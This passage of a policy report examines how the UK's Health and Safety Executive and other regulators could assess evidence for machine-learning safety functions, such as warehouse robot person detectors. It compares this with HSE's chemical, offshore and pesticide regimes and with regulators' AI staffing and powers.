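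The starting frequency matters as well. Chambers again assumes that a person unexpectedly enters the vehicle's path once in ten years, and one of his layers is fencing. Warehouse robots often share their aisles with people and have no fence. If someone stepped into a robot's path once a month and would be hit unless a safety layer worked, his layers without the fence would allow one collision in about 8,000 years per robot, against a target of one in a million years. Chambers calls the worksheet conceptual, so his figures shouldn't be used to judge any real vehicle. But an inspector could try the same subtractions on a real maker's file without understanding the neural network.

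A maker's best answer to questions about the camera is still to fit a conventional laser scanner that stops the robot whatever the camera detects. ISO/IEC's report also covers this arrangement. If the scanner can stop the robot in time, those questions matter far less.

### Why testing alone can't settle it

Functional safety is the engineering of control systems that people depend on for protection. For machines in continuous use, its standards set targets in dangerous failures per hour, and one per million hours is a fairly modest target. By the 3/*n* rule, a maker would need about 3 million hours without a dangerous failure to support that target. A fleet of 100 robots running day and night would take 3.4 years to reach that total. A single dangerous failure in that time would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million hours, or 5.4 years, and the count would restart at zero if the model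 were retrained.

The image test falls far short of the target. If a robot meets five people an hour and fails to see 0.2% of them, it misses someone every 100 hours. That is 10,000 times as often as the target allows, if every miss is dangerous. Most misses probably aren't, since people step aside, but a maker can hardly rely on that in its safety argument.

A more fundamental difficulty with applying hourly targets to learned systems is that engineers developed the targets with random hardware faults in mind. Relays wear out at unpredictable times, so running many of them for a long time gives a good estimate of how often they fail. However, a detector that misses a kneeling woman in dark overalls will miss her again in the same light, and so will the detector in every other robot with the same software. ISO/IEC calls this a systematic failure, meaning that it has a definite cause and only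 a change to the design, or to something similar, will remove it.

The failure rate of a robot's learned detector depends on where the robot works. If a warehouse hires more pickers who kneel in a dim aisle, the rate rises even though the robot hasn't changed. Testers would learn very little about that aisle from a million hours in a bright, tidy test hall. They can still estimate a useful rate for a particular warehouse if they sample the situations in which the robot will work there.

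Standards writers met the same difficulty with ordinary software. The leading functional-safety standard is IEC 61508, and IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025) is a draft of its next edition. The draft acknowledges that the probability of systematic failures cannot, in general, be quantified. It still lets a maker claim the hourly target for a safety function if the maker has met all of the standard's requirements. This is reasonable for conventional software, because engineers know a lot about avoiding mistakes in code and can review one another's work.

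The maker of a robot with a learned detector can't show by measurement that the detector meets the hourly target, and doesn't yet have a well-established development process to point to instead. *Infrastructure-based Autonomous Mobile Robots for Internal Logistics* (2025), a study of warehouse robots, finds that neither code review nor traditional safety assurance practices apply to deep-learning models, the type most vision systems use. It adds that manual testing remains common in industry, and that makers increasingly need to build tests around specific scenarios.

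### How a safety case organises the evidence

The maker can organise this partial evidence in a safety case. The main claim might be that the robot will not injure anyone in warehouses of a stated kind. That claim rests on smaller ones, such as that the maker has identified the conditions in those warehouses, that the detector misses no more than a stated share of approaches, and that the scanner will catch the rest. The maker supports each of these with a document or a test result. Under the IEC draft, a safety case is one way to demonstrate that a system meets the standard. The main benefit for an inspector is that she can go straight to the weakest claim.

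*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), from the University of York, provides a method for the learned part of such a case. It offers reusable patterns of argument and a six-stage process for producing the evidence while developers build the system. Developers first define the component's role in the larger system and the safety requirements that follow from it, then translate those into requirements that a model can meet. After that they assemble the data, train the model, verify it and put it into the machine. Most of the inspector's questions fit into these stages. For instance, coverage, labelling and leakage come under data, and the backup comes under the first and last stages.

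AMLAS suits the robot's camera fairly well. According to *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023), it applies to models that learn from labelled examples before use, and it bases its safety requirements on performance and robustness. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts AMLAS for robots that learn by trial and error, using a goods-delivery vehicle as its example, but leaves testing on a physical robot to future work.

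*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) gives a complete safety case for SMIRK, an emergency braking system for cars that uses a learned pedestrian detector. SMIRK runs only in a simulator, under a deliberately narrow set of conditions. Even so, AMLAS calls for 34 pieces of evidence. An inspector could use that list to see what a maker has left out, but reading all the evidence would take her several days, and she may have dozens of other machines to inspect.

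A robot can have a complete safety case and still be unsafe. AMLAS helps a maker decide what evidence to produce, but the maker still has to decide what miss rate is acceptable. The study of warehouse robots lists deriving such targets for individual deep-learning components as a remaining challenge. The maker also writes the case and chooses the evidence. A developer who split the frames at random may sincerely report that the training and test sets are separate, and the safety case will look the same whether or not that is true.

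### What the standards require so far

ISO/IEC's 2024 report, TR 5469, provides information but sets no requirements. It observes that mature functional-safety standards do not cover AI and that some forbid it. Its successor, TS 22440, is meant to fill that gap. BSI, the British standards body, published the proposal for TS 22440 for comment under the title *Artificial intelligence*. The proposal names autonomous mobile robots as an early use and argues that the lack of comprehensive requirements makes AI difficult for industry to adopt.

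TS 22440 will have three parts. Part 1 will set requirements for use alongside existing functional-safety standards, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a notice from the German standards body DIN. Part 2 will offer guidance and Part 3 worked examples. Specialists in AI and in functional safety are writing the series together. ISO/IEC closed the comment period on the committee draft of Part 3 in April 2026, so that part still needs at least one more round of approval before publication.

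The 2025 draft of the new edition of IEC 61508 sorts AI software into three classes by how well existing safety methods can deal with it. Class I software can follow IEC 61508 as it stands, and class II software must also meet the additional requirements in TS 22440. The draft provides no route to compliance for class III software, although it lets makers apply the standard's safety levels to the hardware that runs it. A deep-learning person detector would probably be in class II at best. IEC registered the final text of the software part for formal approval in June 2026, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for the whole edition. Until then the 2010 edition remains in force.

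Carmakers already have ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI safety that works alongside the two main standards on vehicle electronics, according to *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025). Machinery makers have no equivalent in force. HSE contributes to international standards work and says it wants businesses to manage AI risk "in the same way as any other risk". For now, an inspector who thinks the detector's test was inadequate has to argue from the general duties in the law, with no published standard for what an adequate test would have been.

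### What each depth of checking needs

An inspector who only reads the report can still ask how many recordings the maker used and how the score varies by condition. A vague reply would be a reason to look further. Each row of the table adds to the one above.

| Depth of checking | Documents | Data | Equipment | Skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the report | Technical file; description of the job and the workplace; test report with misses by condition, false stops and software version | Summary results, including the number of recordings, people and sites | An ordinary computer | Machinery safety; enough statistics to apply the 3/*n* rule and allow for clustered images |
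| Auditing how the maker ran the test | Records of filming and labelling; log of every test run; reasons for the threshold; history of updates; safety case | Lists of training and test recordings; the missed images; a random sample of labelled images; both full image sets for a duplicate search | Software that finds near-identical images and compares model files | Experience of training and testing vision models; interviewing developers; functional safety |
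| Running the test again | A test procedure detailed enough to repeat; instructions for operating the robot and its backup systems | All test images and labels; new recordings from a site that the maker did not use | The robot with the software on sale; computers that can run the model; a test area with adjustable lighting, racking and dummies; instruments to measure speed and stopping distance | Machine-learning and robotics engineers; a statistician to design the new sample; technicians who can run physical trials safely |

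## How does HSE judge the safety evidence it already gets from industry?

HSE has spent decades judging safety evidence that companies produce, though it doesn't routinely examine tests like the one on the warehouse robot's camera. Operators of chemical sites and offshore oil and gas installations send it written arguments that they can control their hazards. Pesticide companies send it studies they paid laboratories to run. In all three regimes, HSE reads the evidence and can refuse permission, the company pays for the assessment, and the published procedures include no step for repeating the company's tests. This works reasonably well, for reasons that mostly don't yet apply to machine learning.

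### Safety reports for chemical sites

The Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015, known as COMAH, cover sites that store or use large quantities of dangerous substances, such as refineries. According to *Understanding COMAH*, HSE's 2015 guidance for operators, sites with the largest quantities must write a safety report describing the site, its hazards and the measures that control them. Sites with smaller quantities need only a written accident prevention policy, which inspectors check when they visit.

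HSE assesses the reports jointly with the environmental regulators, and specialists in each subject apply their own criteria. HSE's *General guidance for COMAH establishment operators* lists these criteria for mechanical engineering, process safety, control systems, human factors and emergency response, among others. It also has more than 30 case studies of past accidents, including Flixborough and Bhopal, with an index of the protective measures that were inadequate in each. An assessor reading about a liquefied gas store can therefore look up how similar stores have failed.

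Much of the evidence operators send HSE is a sample. For electrical and control equipment, the examples in HSE's *COMAH Safety reports* include a fault study for one typical high-voltage switchboard and the record of a functional safety assessment. HSE does not expect the operator to send test results for every switchboard on the site.

A new site can't start work until the authorities have assessed its report, and they aim to send their conclusions within 12 months. Operators review their reports every five years, and assessing a revised report takes four months, or six if the changes are significant. An inspection follows six to nine months later. According to the guidance, the authorities prefer to spend time on site rather than in the office, because they want to know whether the report describes the plant accurately. They examine the most critical controls, especially those most likely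 to fail, rather than everything.

HSE charges operators by the hour, and raised its rate from £212 to £218 in April 2026 (HSE, 2026). It also charges for outside experts it brings in and for its laboratory's work, but not for training inspectors. *The Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015* (2015) require the authorities to give their conclusions within a reasonable time or, if necessary, prohibit the site from operating.

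### Offshore safety cases

In 1988 a fire and explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 men. Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, recommended that every offshore operator submit a safety case to HSE, and since the 1992 regulations operating without an accepted one has been an offence. HSE recounts this history in *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* (2020), a review of the current rules.

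HSE now assesses the cases in partnership with the government's offshore environmental regulator. The partnership is called the Offshore Major Accident Regulator, and its *Framework Diagram* (2021) gives a day-by-day timetable. The operator uploads its case to an online portal, and by day 15 a manager reviews it and sends it back if it has little chance of being accepted. Specialists then read the parts assigned to them and write up each shortcoming as an "assessment issue" that the operator has to answer, returning any inadequate answers. They follow a written procedure to resolve differences of professional judgement among themselves. A named official accepts or refuses the case by day 90, or by day 180 for an installation that produces oil or gas.

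A safety case lasts for the lifetime of the installation, but the operator must get HSE's acceptance before making any material change. The operator must also review the case thoroughly at least every five years and send HSE a summary, according to HSE's *Thorough Reviews*. Under a similar rule for warehouse robots, the maker would have to submit a retrained camera model before sending it to customers, which would settle whether the retrained model counts as a new product.

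A regulator can probably scrutinise a company's safety argument for a small fraction of what the company spends on it. When 320 offshore installations moved to the current rules between 2015 and 2018, the regulator charged each about £8,100, while the operators' own costs averaged about £130,000. At the 2026 offshore rate of £332 an hour, £8,100 would buy about 24 hours of HSE's time. Most of those cases were revisions, and a new installation would probably need more of HSE's time.

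HSE can work with so few resources partly because the operator must have an independent person verify that safety-critical items, such as fire pumps and gas detectors, are suitable and stay in good condition. HSE's inspectors told the 2020 review that recent changes had made this verification more robust.

It is harder to say how well the regime works. Oil & Gas Journal's *Offshore Northern Europe U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges* reports that HSE had accepted 225 cases by the end of November 1995 and refused none. HSE accepted many of them only after the operators had committed to major improvements, so the threat of refusal probably did some good, though the lack of refusals could also be a sign of leniency. An official evaluation in 1995 used figures from a sample of the operating companies to estimate that the regime had cut average individual risk by about 70%.

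In the 2020 review, 95% of industry respondents and 93% of HSE inspectors agreed that the system was the most effective way to control major hazards offshore. These are the opinions of people who run the system, and the review didn't measure accidents. Respondents also complained that assessors contradicted one another and safety cases had grown so long and repetitive that the workforce couldn't use them.

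### Pesticide applications

Pesticide approval is closer to the robot case because HSE is judging a product that the maker has tested before sale. The application contains studies of how toxic the pesticide is, what residues it leaves on food, how it affects wildlife and water, and whether it works.

HSE's *Pesticide product application process* describes several stages at which an application can fail. Staff first check that the application is complete, and HSE charges for this check even if they reject it. For most new products, specialists then spend about four weeks deciding whether the evidence is good enough to evaluate. They can reject an application because it uses the wrong toxicity values, relies on data the applicant has no right to use, or describes the proposed use inconsistently. The applicant can't correct a rejected application and has to submit a new one. For a new active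 substance, the ingredient that makes a pesticide work, HSE has 45 days to decide whether the application is admissible, and up to three months more if it asks for further information.

HSE then carries out a full evaluation. It aims to finish purely administrative applications in six weeks, but the regulation behind the process allows a year for a decision on a product, and longer if HSE needs more data. When HSE asks for more data, it adds the waiting time to its target, and it charges for evaluating new studies. An applicant who doesn't answer risks refusal.

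HSE's evaluators assess the data in the studies as well as checking that the studies are there. In April 2024 HSE's *Latest news and updates* (2024) advertised three posts for senior regulatory toxicologists to "independently evaluate data" from animal studies, laboratory tests, computer methods and published research. A toxicologist might look at the results for individual rats, decide that a liver effect the company had dismissed was real, and set a lower safe dose. She can do this without repeating the study because the report includes the results for every animal. An inspector who has only the robot's 99.8% score can't reanalyse the results in this way.

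HSE says it gives permission only when applicants have sufficiently reassured it, so an applicant who leaves a doubt unresolved can't sell the product. The maker of a warehouse robot, however, can sell it unless HSE finds a reason to object.

### Why HSE can rely on tests it didn't run

Most of the studies in a pesticide application follow a standard method. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, publishes guidelines for testing chemicals. Its guideline for a 90-day feeding study in rodents calls for at least ten males and ten females at each of at least three doses, with an untreated group for comparison, and specifies which organs to examine. The company therefore has little room to design a study that favours its product. A toxicologist who has read many such studies will also notice if the untreated rats look unusually ill.

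Learned safety functions have no such method. The maker of the robot's camera designs its own test, and nobody has yet published a method for testing how well a camera detects people in a warehouse that is equivalent to the rat study.

HSE also has reason to believe results that come from inspected laboratories. In the 1970s American officials discovered that Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, which tested chemicals for many manufacturers, had fabricated data. Governments responded with Good Laboratory Practice, rules for how laboratories conduct and document safety studies. One named person is responsible for each study and approves a written plan before it begins. Staff record raw data as they collect it and explain any later correction. Quality assurance staff who play no part in the study inspect the work, and the laboratory keeps the records and samples so that someone can reconstruct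 the study years later.

In Britain the medicines regulator, the MHRA, inspects laboratories against these rules on behalf of all the regulators that use their results, so HSE's pesticide assessors can rely on the MHRA's inspections. OECD countries also accept one another's studies if the laboratories followed both the guidelines and Good Laboratory Practice, so a company needn't repeat a study for each country.

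Good Laboratory Practice would help with some of the weaknesses in the robot maker's test. A written plan would set the alarm threshold before the test, and the archive would hold the training images that the camera's supplier deleted. Good Laboratory Practice wouldn't help with a badly chosen test, such as one that films only people standing up, so HSE needs standard methods as well as honest laboratories. Britain has no equivalent inspection programme for laboratories that test learned safety functions, and many makers run those tests in-house.

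HSE has specialist assessors for chemicals and major hazards, and says it is building up its experience in AI. It also has a Science and Research Centre at Buxton in Derbyshire. HSE's *Annual science review* (2026) describes the scientists' work as investigating real incidents, doing research and developing standards, including standards for AI. Buxton therefore supports HSE's assessors mainly by explaining how things fail. It seems a natural place to test how robots respond to dummies moving in front of them, but HSE hasn't described a facility there for testing the AI models inside robots.

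HSE charges fees for its work on chemicals and major hazards, but hardly any for machinery that uses machine learning. A maker that certifies its own robot makes no application, so HSE has nothing to charge for. HSE can bill a business £188 an hour under its fee for intervention scheme, but only when it finds a material breach of the law. If an inspector spends a week on a technical file and finds it sound, HSE bears the cost.

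HSE also knows which chemical sites and offshore installations to ask for safety evidence. Chemical sites must notify it that they exist, and there were 320 offshore installations in the 2015 transition, few enough to list by name. But nobody keeps a list of British workplaces whose safety functions use machine learning.

A learned system on a major hazard site would be easier for HSE to control. A refinery that wanted to use one to shut a valve in an emergency would have to justify that choice in its safety report. HSE could demand evidence, charge for reading it and stop the plant. HSE has been studying how AI affects process safety at such sites, with support from AISI. HSE's assessors would still lack a standard test, but they would have all the other advantages of the COMAH regime.

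### What happened when HSE took over chemicals work from the EU

Until the end of 2020 Britain shared chemicals regulation with the EU, where one country typically assessed a substance and the others used its report. HSE then became Great Britain's independent regulator for pesticides, and its work on biocides, such as disinfectants and rat poisons, also grew. The National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament, found in *Regulating after EU Exit* (2022) that HSE had lost access to EU data it had relied on and was struggling to recruit specialists such as toxicologists. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee raised the same concerns later that year.

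HSE's chemicals division has since grown from 262 staff in January 2021 to about 450 in November 2025, according to *Latest Regulatory Updates from HSE*, a presentation by one of the division's heads of unit (Penrose, 2025). To grow that much, it had to fill about 566 vacancies, or three for every post it added. Some were filled by internal moves, which still leave someone new to the work. HSE concentrated on hiring graduate scientists and specialists in fields such as toxicology, and Penrose lists raising their level of experience as work still to do. Nearly five years after the handover, HSE was also still deciding how best to use its most experienced staff.

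HSE made 711 pesticide decisions in 2023/24 and 780 the following year. Its performance report for 2025/26 gives 830, against a plan of 720. For biocides, it delivered 239 permissions against a plan of 115. These figures compare HSE's output with its own plan, not with the number of applications companies had made. About 330 biocide applications were still waiting in February 2026, according to King (2026), in *HSE proposes chemical regulation changes*.

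BPCA (2026), the trade association for pest controllers, says HSE beat its target of delivering 95% of planned biocide permissions on time. The government extended the deadlines behind that target in 2022 to help HSE with a surge of applications and the loss of old EU reports. HSE plans to deliver 190 permissions in 2026/27. If each permission clears one application, the backlog would take about 21 months to clear at that rate, even with no new applications. BPCA has an interest in faster approvals, but its chief executive asked a fair question at HSE's annual meeting in July 2026: how would HSE complete every application on time, since delays had cost some members a lot of money? HSE did not answer that day.

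HSE has also reduced its workload. HSE (2026), its response to a consultation on chemicals law, deals with proposals to recognise biocide approvals from abroad and to remove expiry dates. BPCA reports that HSE has postponed the expiry dates of 173 substances. HSE has also extended the approvals of many pesticide substances, and its *Active substance renewals* said in January 2026 that it was still developing a British renewal programme with other parts of government. The government is now negotiating an agreement with the EU on food and plant health that will cover pesticides (Fresh Produce Consortium, *HSE Monitoring and Control of PPPs in the UK Report 2025*, 2026).

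Recognising an approval from a competent regulator elsewhere is sensible, and HSE would waste public money if it repeated all of the EU's work. The drawback of extending approvals is that substances stay on sale on the strength of older evidence. HSE would face the same choices if it had to assess learned safety functions and couldn't keep up. It would start from a weaker position than in 2021, when it already had 262 people in its chemicals division, applicants who paid fees and accepted test methods.

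### AI-guided pesticide sprayers

HSE says the focus of its AI work for 2026/27 will include "evaluating pesticide spraying equipment that uses AI to identify targets". Some new sprayers use cameras to pick out weeds as they cross a field, and open a nozzle only over a weed. HSE lists the evaluation as an example of working with industry to use new technology under existing rules. It has not published a method, a timetable or any results. Nor has it said whose equipment it will evaluate, or whether it will run trials itself or read the makers' trials.

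Penrose cites the policy behind the work, the UK Pesticides National Action Plan 2025, which commits the government to reviewing regulatory barriers to precision spraying. The same plan covers spraying from drones, where HSE is further ahead and has already issued experimental permits. Williams (2026), in slides for a seminar on weeds, lists what companies must show to get drone spraying approved: that the spray works, how far it drifts, what residues it leaves, and how it affects operators and the environment. The list doesn't cover whether a camera can recognise a weed. Britain took the lead in an OECD group on drone spraying in 2019, the group reported on the state of knowledge in 2021, and HSE is now evaluating a database of trials on the OECD's behalf. Agreeing how to test drone spraying has therefore taken about seven years so far, without the added difficulty of software that learns.

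How much the AI in a camera-guided sprayer matters to safety depends on what HSE has already approved. Suppose HSE has approved a weedkiller for spraying over a whole field at a certain dose. If the camera mistakes every crop plant for a weed, the sprayer treats the whole field. The farmer saves no weedkiller, but the risk is no greater than HSE has already accepted.

Suppose HSE approves a stronger product only for camera-guided sprayers, because the maker's trials show that they treat 10% of a field. On a farm with a different soil colour and a leafier crop, the camera detects weeds where there are none and the machine treats 40%. The soil and groundwater then receive four times as much chemical as HSE assumed. The approval therefore depends on the camera's rate of false alarms, while missed weeds would matter mostly to the farmer. HSE would have to ask the same questions about the sprayer's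 test fields as about the robot's warehouses.

HSE's work on pesticides has helped prepare it for these questions. Pesticide companies already run field trials at several sites and in several seasons, because a weedkiller that works in Norfolk may fail in Fife. Assessors are used to asking whether the trials represent the farms where people will use the product. If an evaluation reported the share of each field treated, broken down by crop, soil and light, at farms the developers hadn't used for training, HSE would have a tested method it could adapt for other machines.

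The weed detector would still be an easier case than the warehouse robot, because HSE can limit the damage from a bad detector by approving only doses that would be safe if applied to the whole field. The robot has a comparable safeguard only if its maker has fitted a conventional scanner as a backup.

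## How much AI expertise do HSE and other British regulators have?

HSE's chemicals division had about 450 staff in November 2025. HSE does not appear to have published a similar figure for AI, so an outsider can't tell how many of its staff could check a test of a warehouse robot's camera. It does publish its total staff, spending and inspections, which give some idea of its capacity for a new kind of work.

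### HSE's staff, money and inspections

HSE employed the equivalent of 2,986 full-time staff in 2024/25 and spent £310 million, according to its *Annual Report and Accounts 2024/25* (2025). The government provided £206 million and HSE earned or recovered another £126 million, which together exceed its spending. HSE's charges don't always cover the work they are meant to pay for. The draft minutes of its January board meeting (HSE, 2026) record shortfalls, particularly on COMAH work, and note that the environment department was making up the difference on chemicals regulation.

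HSE's staff total is a poor guide to how many people inspect machines, because it includes lawyers, toxicologists and administrators. Much of its recent growth has come from new duties, including a larger role in chemicals. HSE also set up the Building Safety Regulator, which oversees about 12,500 higher-risk buildings in England. The government has since moved that work to a separate body, and in January 2026 HSE expected to transfer the staff by 1 June. HSE's total will probably fall, even if it keeps every machinery inspector.

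Hazards, a magazine that campaigns for safer workplaces, reports that HSE's inspections have fallen by more than a third in a decade and that HSE has fewer inspectors. The magazine blames reduced funding, deregulation by successive governments and HSE managers who, it says, have embraced a hands-off role. This explanation is partisan, but the fall in inspections is less open to dispute. Fewer inspections need not mean less safety if HSE chooses them better, which it says it is doing.

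In 2024/25 HSE completed over 13,200 inspections against a plan of 14,000, partly because training inspectors took longer than it expected. Over 7,000 of them focused on health. HSE's latest business plan again includes around 14,000 inspections and focuses heavily on health, according to Make UK (2026). This is a reasonable priority, since HSE estimates that 1.9 million people suffered work-related ill health in 2024/25, while 124 workers died in accidents. But it means that an inspector visiting a warehouse that uses robots will often be there to check noise or lifting rather than the robots.

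Many inspectors are also new. Trainees carried out 65% of the 43 inspections in a two-day campaign in Hull in November 2025. HSE intended the campaign partly as training, so that share isn't typical, but new inspectors already have a lot to learn besides machine learning.

The first official to see the robot may well work for the local council. HSE's board heard in January that councils have trouble recruiting and keeping competent health and safety staff, and that food inspections compete for the same officers' time. The evidence was 324 annual returns, a response rate above 95%, so the problem is probably widespread. HSE's business plan for 2025/26 describes a national service that sorts councils' requests for specialist support. A council officer worried about the robot's camera can therefore send her question there, provided she realises that it needs a specialist.

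### What HSE has published about its AI capability

HSE's statement on AI describes an internal common interest group where staff from across the organisation share knowledge and identify problems. HSE also says it is building its capability and experience in AI "across specialist and scientific areas", with help from industry and universities where appropriate. It discusses AI with other safety regulators through a sub-group of the UK Health and Safety Regulators Network, and it monitors developments abroad. The statement mentions the guidance planned for 2026/27, but doesn't give the number of specialists, the budget for the work or a date by which HSE expects to have enough of either.

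A review by HSE's Science Quality Assurance Group is more informative. The group examined HSE's scientific work on AI and presented the results to the board in January 2026. According to the minutes, it praised the scientists' commitment and expertise, their attention to quality, and the common interest group. It recommended ways to build on what it called a sound footing, and told the board that the review had given it assurance. This is encouraging, but the group was reviewing research. Checking a maker's evidence is different work, because the regulator has a deadline and an incomplete file, and the company may dispute the findings in court.

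The minutes also record an assurance to the board that HSE's combination of policy, science and regulatory staff enables inspectors "to be competent in assessing how risks are being managed". Inspectors probably are competent to assess how employers manage the risks. An inspector can see whether a warehouse manager has kept robots and pickers apart without knowing how the camera system was trained to recognise people. But she would need a specialist to discover that the maker had split its video footage at random between training and testing, and the minutes don't record how many specialists she could call on.

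HSE has some people with relevant skills. Chambers and colleagues used a language model to sort their survey responses, and HSE also uses AI to analyse inspection reports and descriptions of incidents. Anyone who has built such a tool will have dealt with badly labelled data, but far fewer people will also understand stopping distances and functional safety. An inspector of machinery that uses machine learning needs help from experts in both AI and machine safety. HSE intended to finish a workforce plan for its future capability by March 2026, which would be a good place to estimate how many of each it needs.

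Regulators can also buy expertise. HSE's bulletin *Health and safety updates* (2026) invites engineers to take part in a survey, run for HSE by the firm Emlyn Square, about how AI tools influence safety decisions in critical infrastructure. The Office for Nuclear Regulation has put on its website *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a study by the consultancy Adelard of what makes AI difficult to assure, such as behaviour that depends on data. Adelard worked through several versions between April 2025 and March 2026. Studies like this can bring a regulator's own staff up to date, but the regulator still needs people who can apply them to a particular machine.

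HSE might not need many AI specialists. Suppose one specialist takes three weeks to audit the evidence behind a learned safety function and works 200 days a year. Five specialists could audit about 66 products a year. If those products were a random sample and the audits found no serious flaws in the makers' tests, HSE could use the 3/*n* rule to say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 5% of makers' tests were seriously flawed. Drawing the sample would be harder for HSE than for the DVSA, which has a record of every MOT.

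### Ofcom, the ICO and the EHRC

Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* counts at least 13 British regulators whose responsibilities touch on AI. Three of them gave evidence on 4 February 2026 to the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a cross-party committee of MPs and peers: Ofcom, which regulates communications and online safety; the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law; and the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC). HSE was not among the witnesses. Sir Desmond Swayne, a Conservative MP, asked what would make regulating AI easier, and listed resources, technical expertise, legal powers and clearer guidance as possibilities. The answers are in the committee's uncorrected transcript, *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2026).

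Ofcom gave the only staffing figures. Andrew Breeze, its director for online safety technology policy, said Ofcom had around 100 technology experts and around 60 experts in AI and machine learning. He didn't say whether the 60 were part of the 100, or what qualified someone as an expert. He said the pace of change was Ofcom's biggest challenge, and called it "a challenge that we are resourced to meet".

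Even 60 AI experts are few for Ofcom, which regulates about 150,000 online services according to Breeze, or 2,500 for each expert. Ofcom must therefore rely mostly on what companies tell it and choose a small number to investigate closely. HSE would be in the same position with robots, and its experts would also have to travel to them.

The EHRC described a much tighter budget. Its chair, Mary-Ann Stephenson, said the government had set it at £17.1 million in 2012, then the minimum the EHRC needed to perform its legal functions. It had not changed since, although the EHRC expected a small rise in the coming year. She called the freeze a 35% cut and said the EHRC had taken on extra duties in the meantime. HSE spends about 18 times as much, though on a much wider range of work.

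Stephenson said that the EHRC had strong powers to gather evidence and could examine the data behind a system that seemed to discriminate. However, her main example of biased software came from a test the EHRC had not run. It was in a Home Office report of November 2025 on the facial recognition algorithm used with the police national database, in which false matches reached 9.9% for black women. The EHRC could act on that result because the Home Office had published it. If a private company had kept a similar result to itself, the EHRC would have needed a reason to suspect it and then staff to pursue it.

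William Malcolm, an executive director at the ICO, gave no staff numbers. He said the ICO could always do more with more money but worked within its budget. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act, the ICO will be able to compel witnesses and require a company to pay for a technical report by a third party. Malcolm said such reports would let the ICO "look under the hood" at how companies build and test their models.

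### Promises of help since 2022

The Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, had already reported the shortage of skills in 2022. Its report, *Common Regulatory Capacity for AI*, drew on interviews with staff at regulators of different sizes and in different sectors. The government's Office for AI commissioned the work, and a group of regulators convened by the ICO advised on it. The report found gaps in the readiness of the regulatory system as a whole, of individual organisations and of their staff, with many regulators at an early stage. Interviewees described limited knowledge and skills, poor coordination, tight resources and difficulty in attracting and keeping talented staff. The Institute proposed a shared hub of expertise.

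The study is limited as evidence because the regulators were describing their own shortcomings, and some had an obvious interest in a conclusion that would bring them more help. The Institute also set out to study capacity, so it was likely to find capacity problems, although interviewees wanted someone to map gaps in the rules too. The study predates the public release of ChatGPT, so it is a better guide to where regulators started than to where they are now.

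In February 2024 the government announced £10 million to help regulators develop their AI skills and tools. Shared equally among 13 regulators, that would have been about £770,000 each, enough to fund a small team for only a year or two. It is difficult to trace what the money achieved. None of the three witnesses mentioned it when Swayne asked about resources, which is weak evidence that it had not transformed their work.

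When the government asked regulators to apply five principles for AI, including safety and fairness, the EHRC said that it would need more money to do so and had received none, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Equalities watchdog expresses concern at its limited ability to respond to risks*. Stephenson told the committee that in early 2025 the government had promised to discuss regulators' future capacity with them before its spending review. She said this discussion never took place with the EHRC. She did not speak for other regulators, so HSE may have had a different experience.

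### The Joint Committee's case for new powers

The committee published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* on 14 September 2026. It had opened the inquiry in July 2025 to find out whether existing law protected human rights as the use of AI grew. It received more than 70 written submissions and held ten oral sessions with academics, campaigners, technology companies, regulators and the minister for AI. The committee heard a broad range of opinion, but it was collecting arguments and examples rather than measuring regulators' performance.

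Its main complaint was that the legal landscape is "patchy and confused", with many regulators responsible for some AI harms and no single body to coordinate them. In its press release, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, the committee said that regulators lack the power to test AI systems before release or to block those with unacceptable risks. It proposed an AI Bill and a new regulator.

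Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, asked the witnesses whether any of them could refuse approval for a new AI product, as a regulator can for a medicine. Stephenson said that the EHRC could not. Malcolm said that companies must consult the ICO about some high-risk uses of personal data, but that the ICO has "no veto as such". Whether regulators need such a power is more contentious. Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI* reports that the ICO told the committee that the problems AI posed for privacy were complex but not "insurmountable under the current legislation".

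Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026) also raise practical objections to the committee's proposal in *AI & Human Rights*, a commentary from the law firm Brabners. They warn that a single body might lack the specialist knowledge to understand AI in very different industries. They add that technology companies worry about the effect on innovation, since developers keep changing their systems after release.

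The government had until 14 November 2026 to reply. The campaign group Privacy International says in *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* that the deadline passed without any commitments.

### Do regulators lack resources or powers?

Regulators' testimony on money varied more than the Computer Weekly headline suggests. Of the three witnesses in February, only Stephenson called resources one of her organisation's biggest problems. Breeze said that Ofcom was resourced to meet its main challenge, and Malcolm made a modest general remark. At another committee session, a witness accused the government of having no plans to address "significant gaps in regulatory capability and resourcing", according to a UK Parliament transcript. Together with the Turing interviews, this testimony is fair evidence that many regulators have too few skilled people, but it doesn't show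 that all of them do.

Ofcom provides the best evidence for the other diagnosis, that the law limits regulators. It has dozens of AI experts, yet Breeze told the committee that it can't act against legal misinformation, because Parliament decided to leave such content out of the Online Safety Act except where it harms children. Some new chatbots and image generators are also outside the Act or borderline cases. Hiring another 60 experts wouldn't change what the Act covers.

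The EHRC is in the opposite position. Stephenson said its difficulty with biased AI was "less about powers" than about capacity, and gave the example of an Uber Eats courier whom a facial recognition check had locked out of work. He had a legal right not to suffer discrimination, but he couldn't have afforded to go to court without the EHRC's support. If the EHRC can pay for only a few such cases, most people in his position will get no remedy, however strong the law is.

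The committee complained that British law applies to AI mainly when someone uses it, and so leaves the burden on users instead of designers. This doesn't describe HSE's position very well, because the machinery laws it enforces place duties directly on makers and suppliers, and it has powers to examine a robot and its technical file after sale. HSE does not appear to have published an example of an inspector using these powers to examine the test of a learned safety function. More powers wouldn't help HSE much until it has staff who can use its existing ones.

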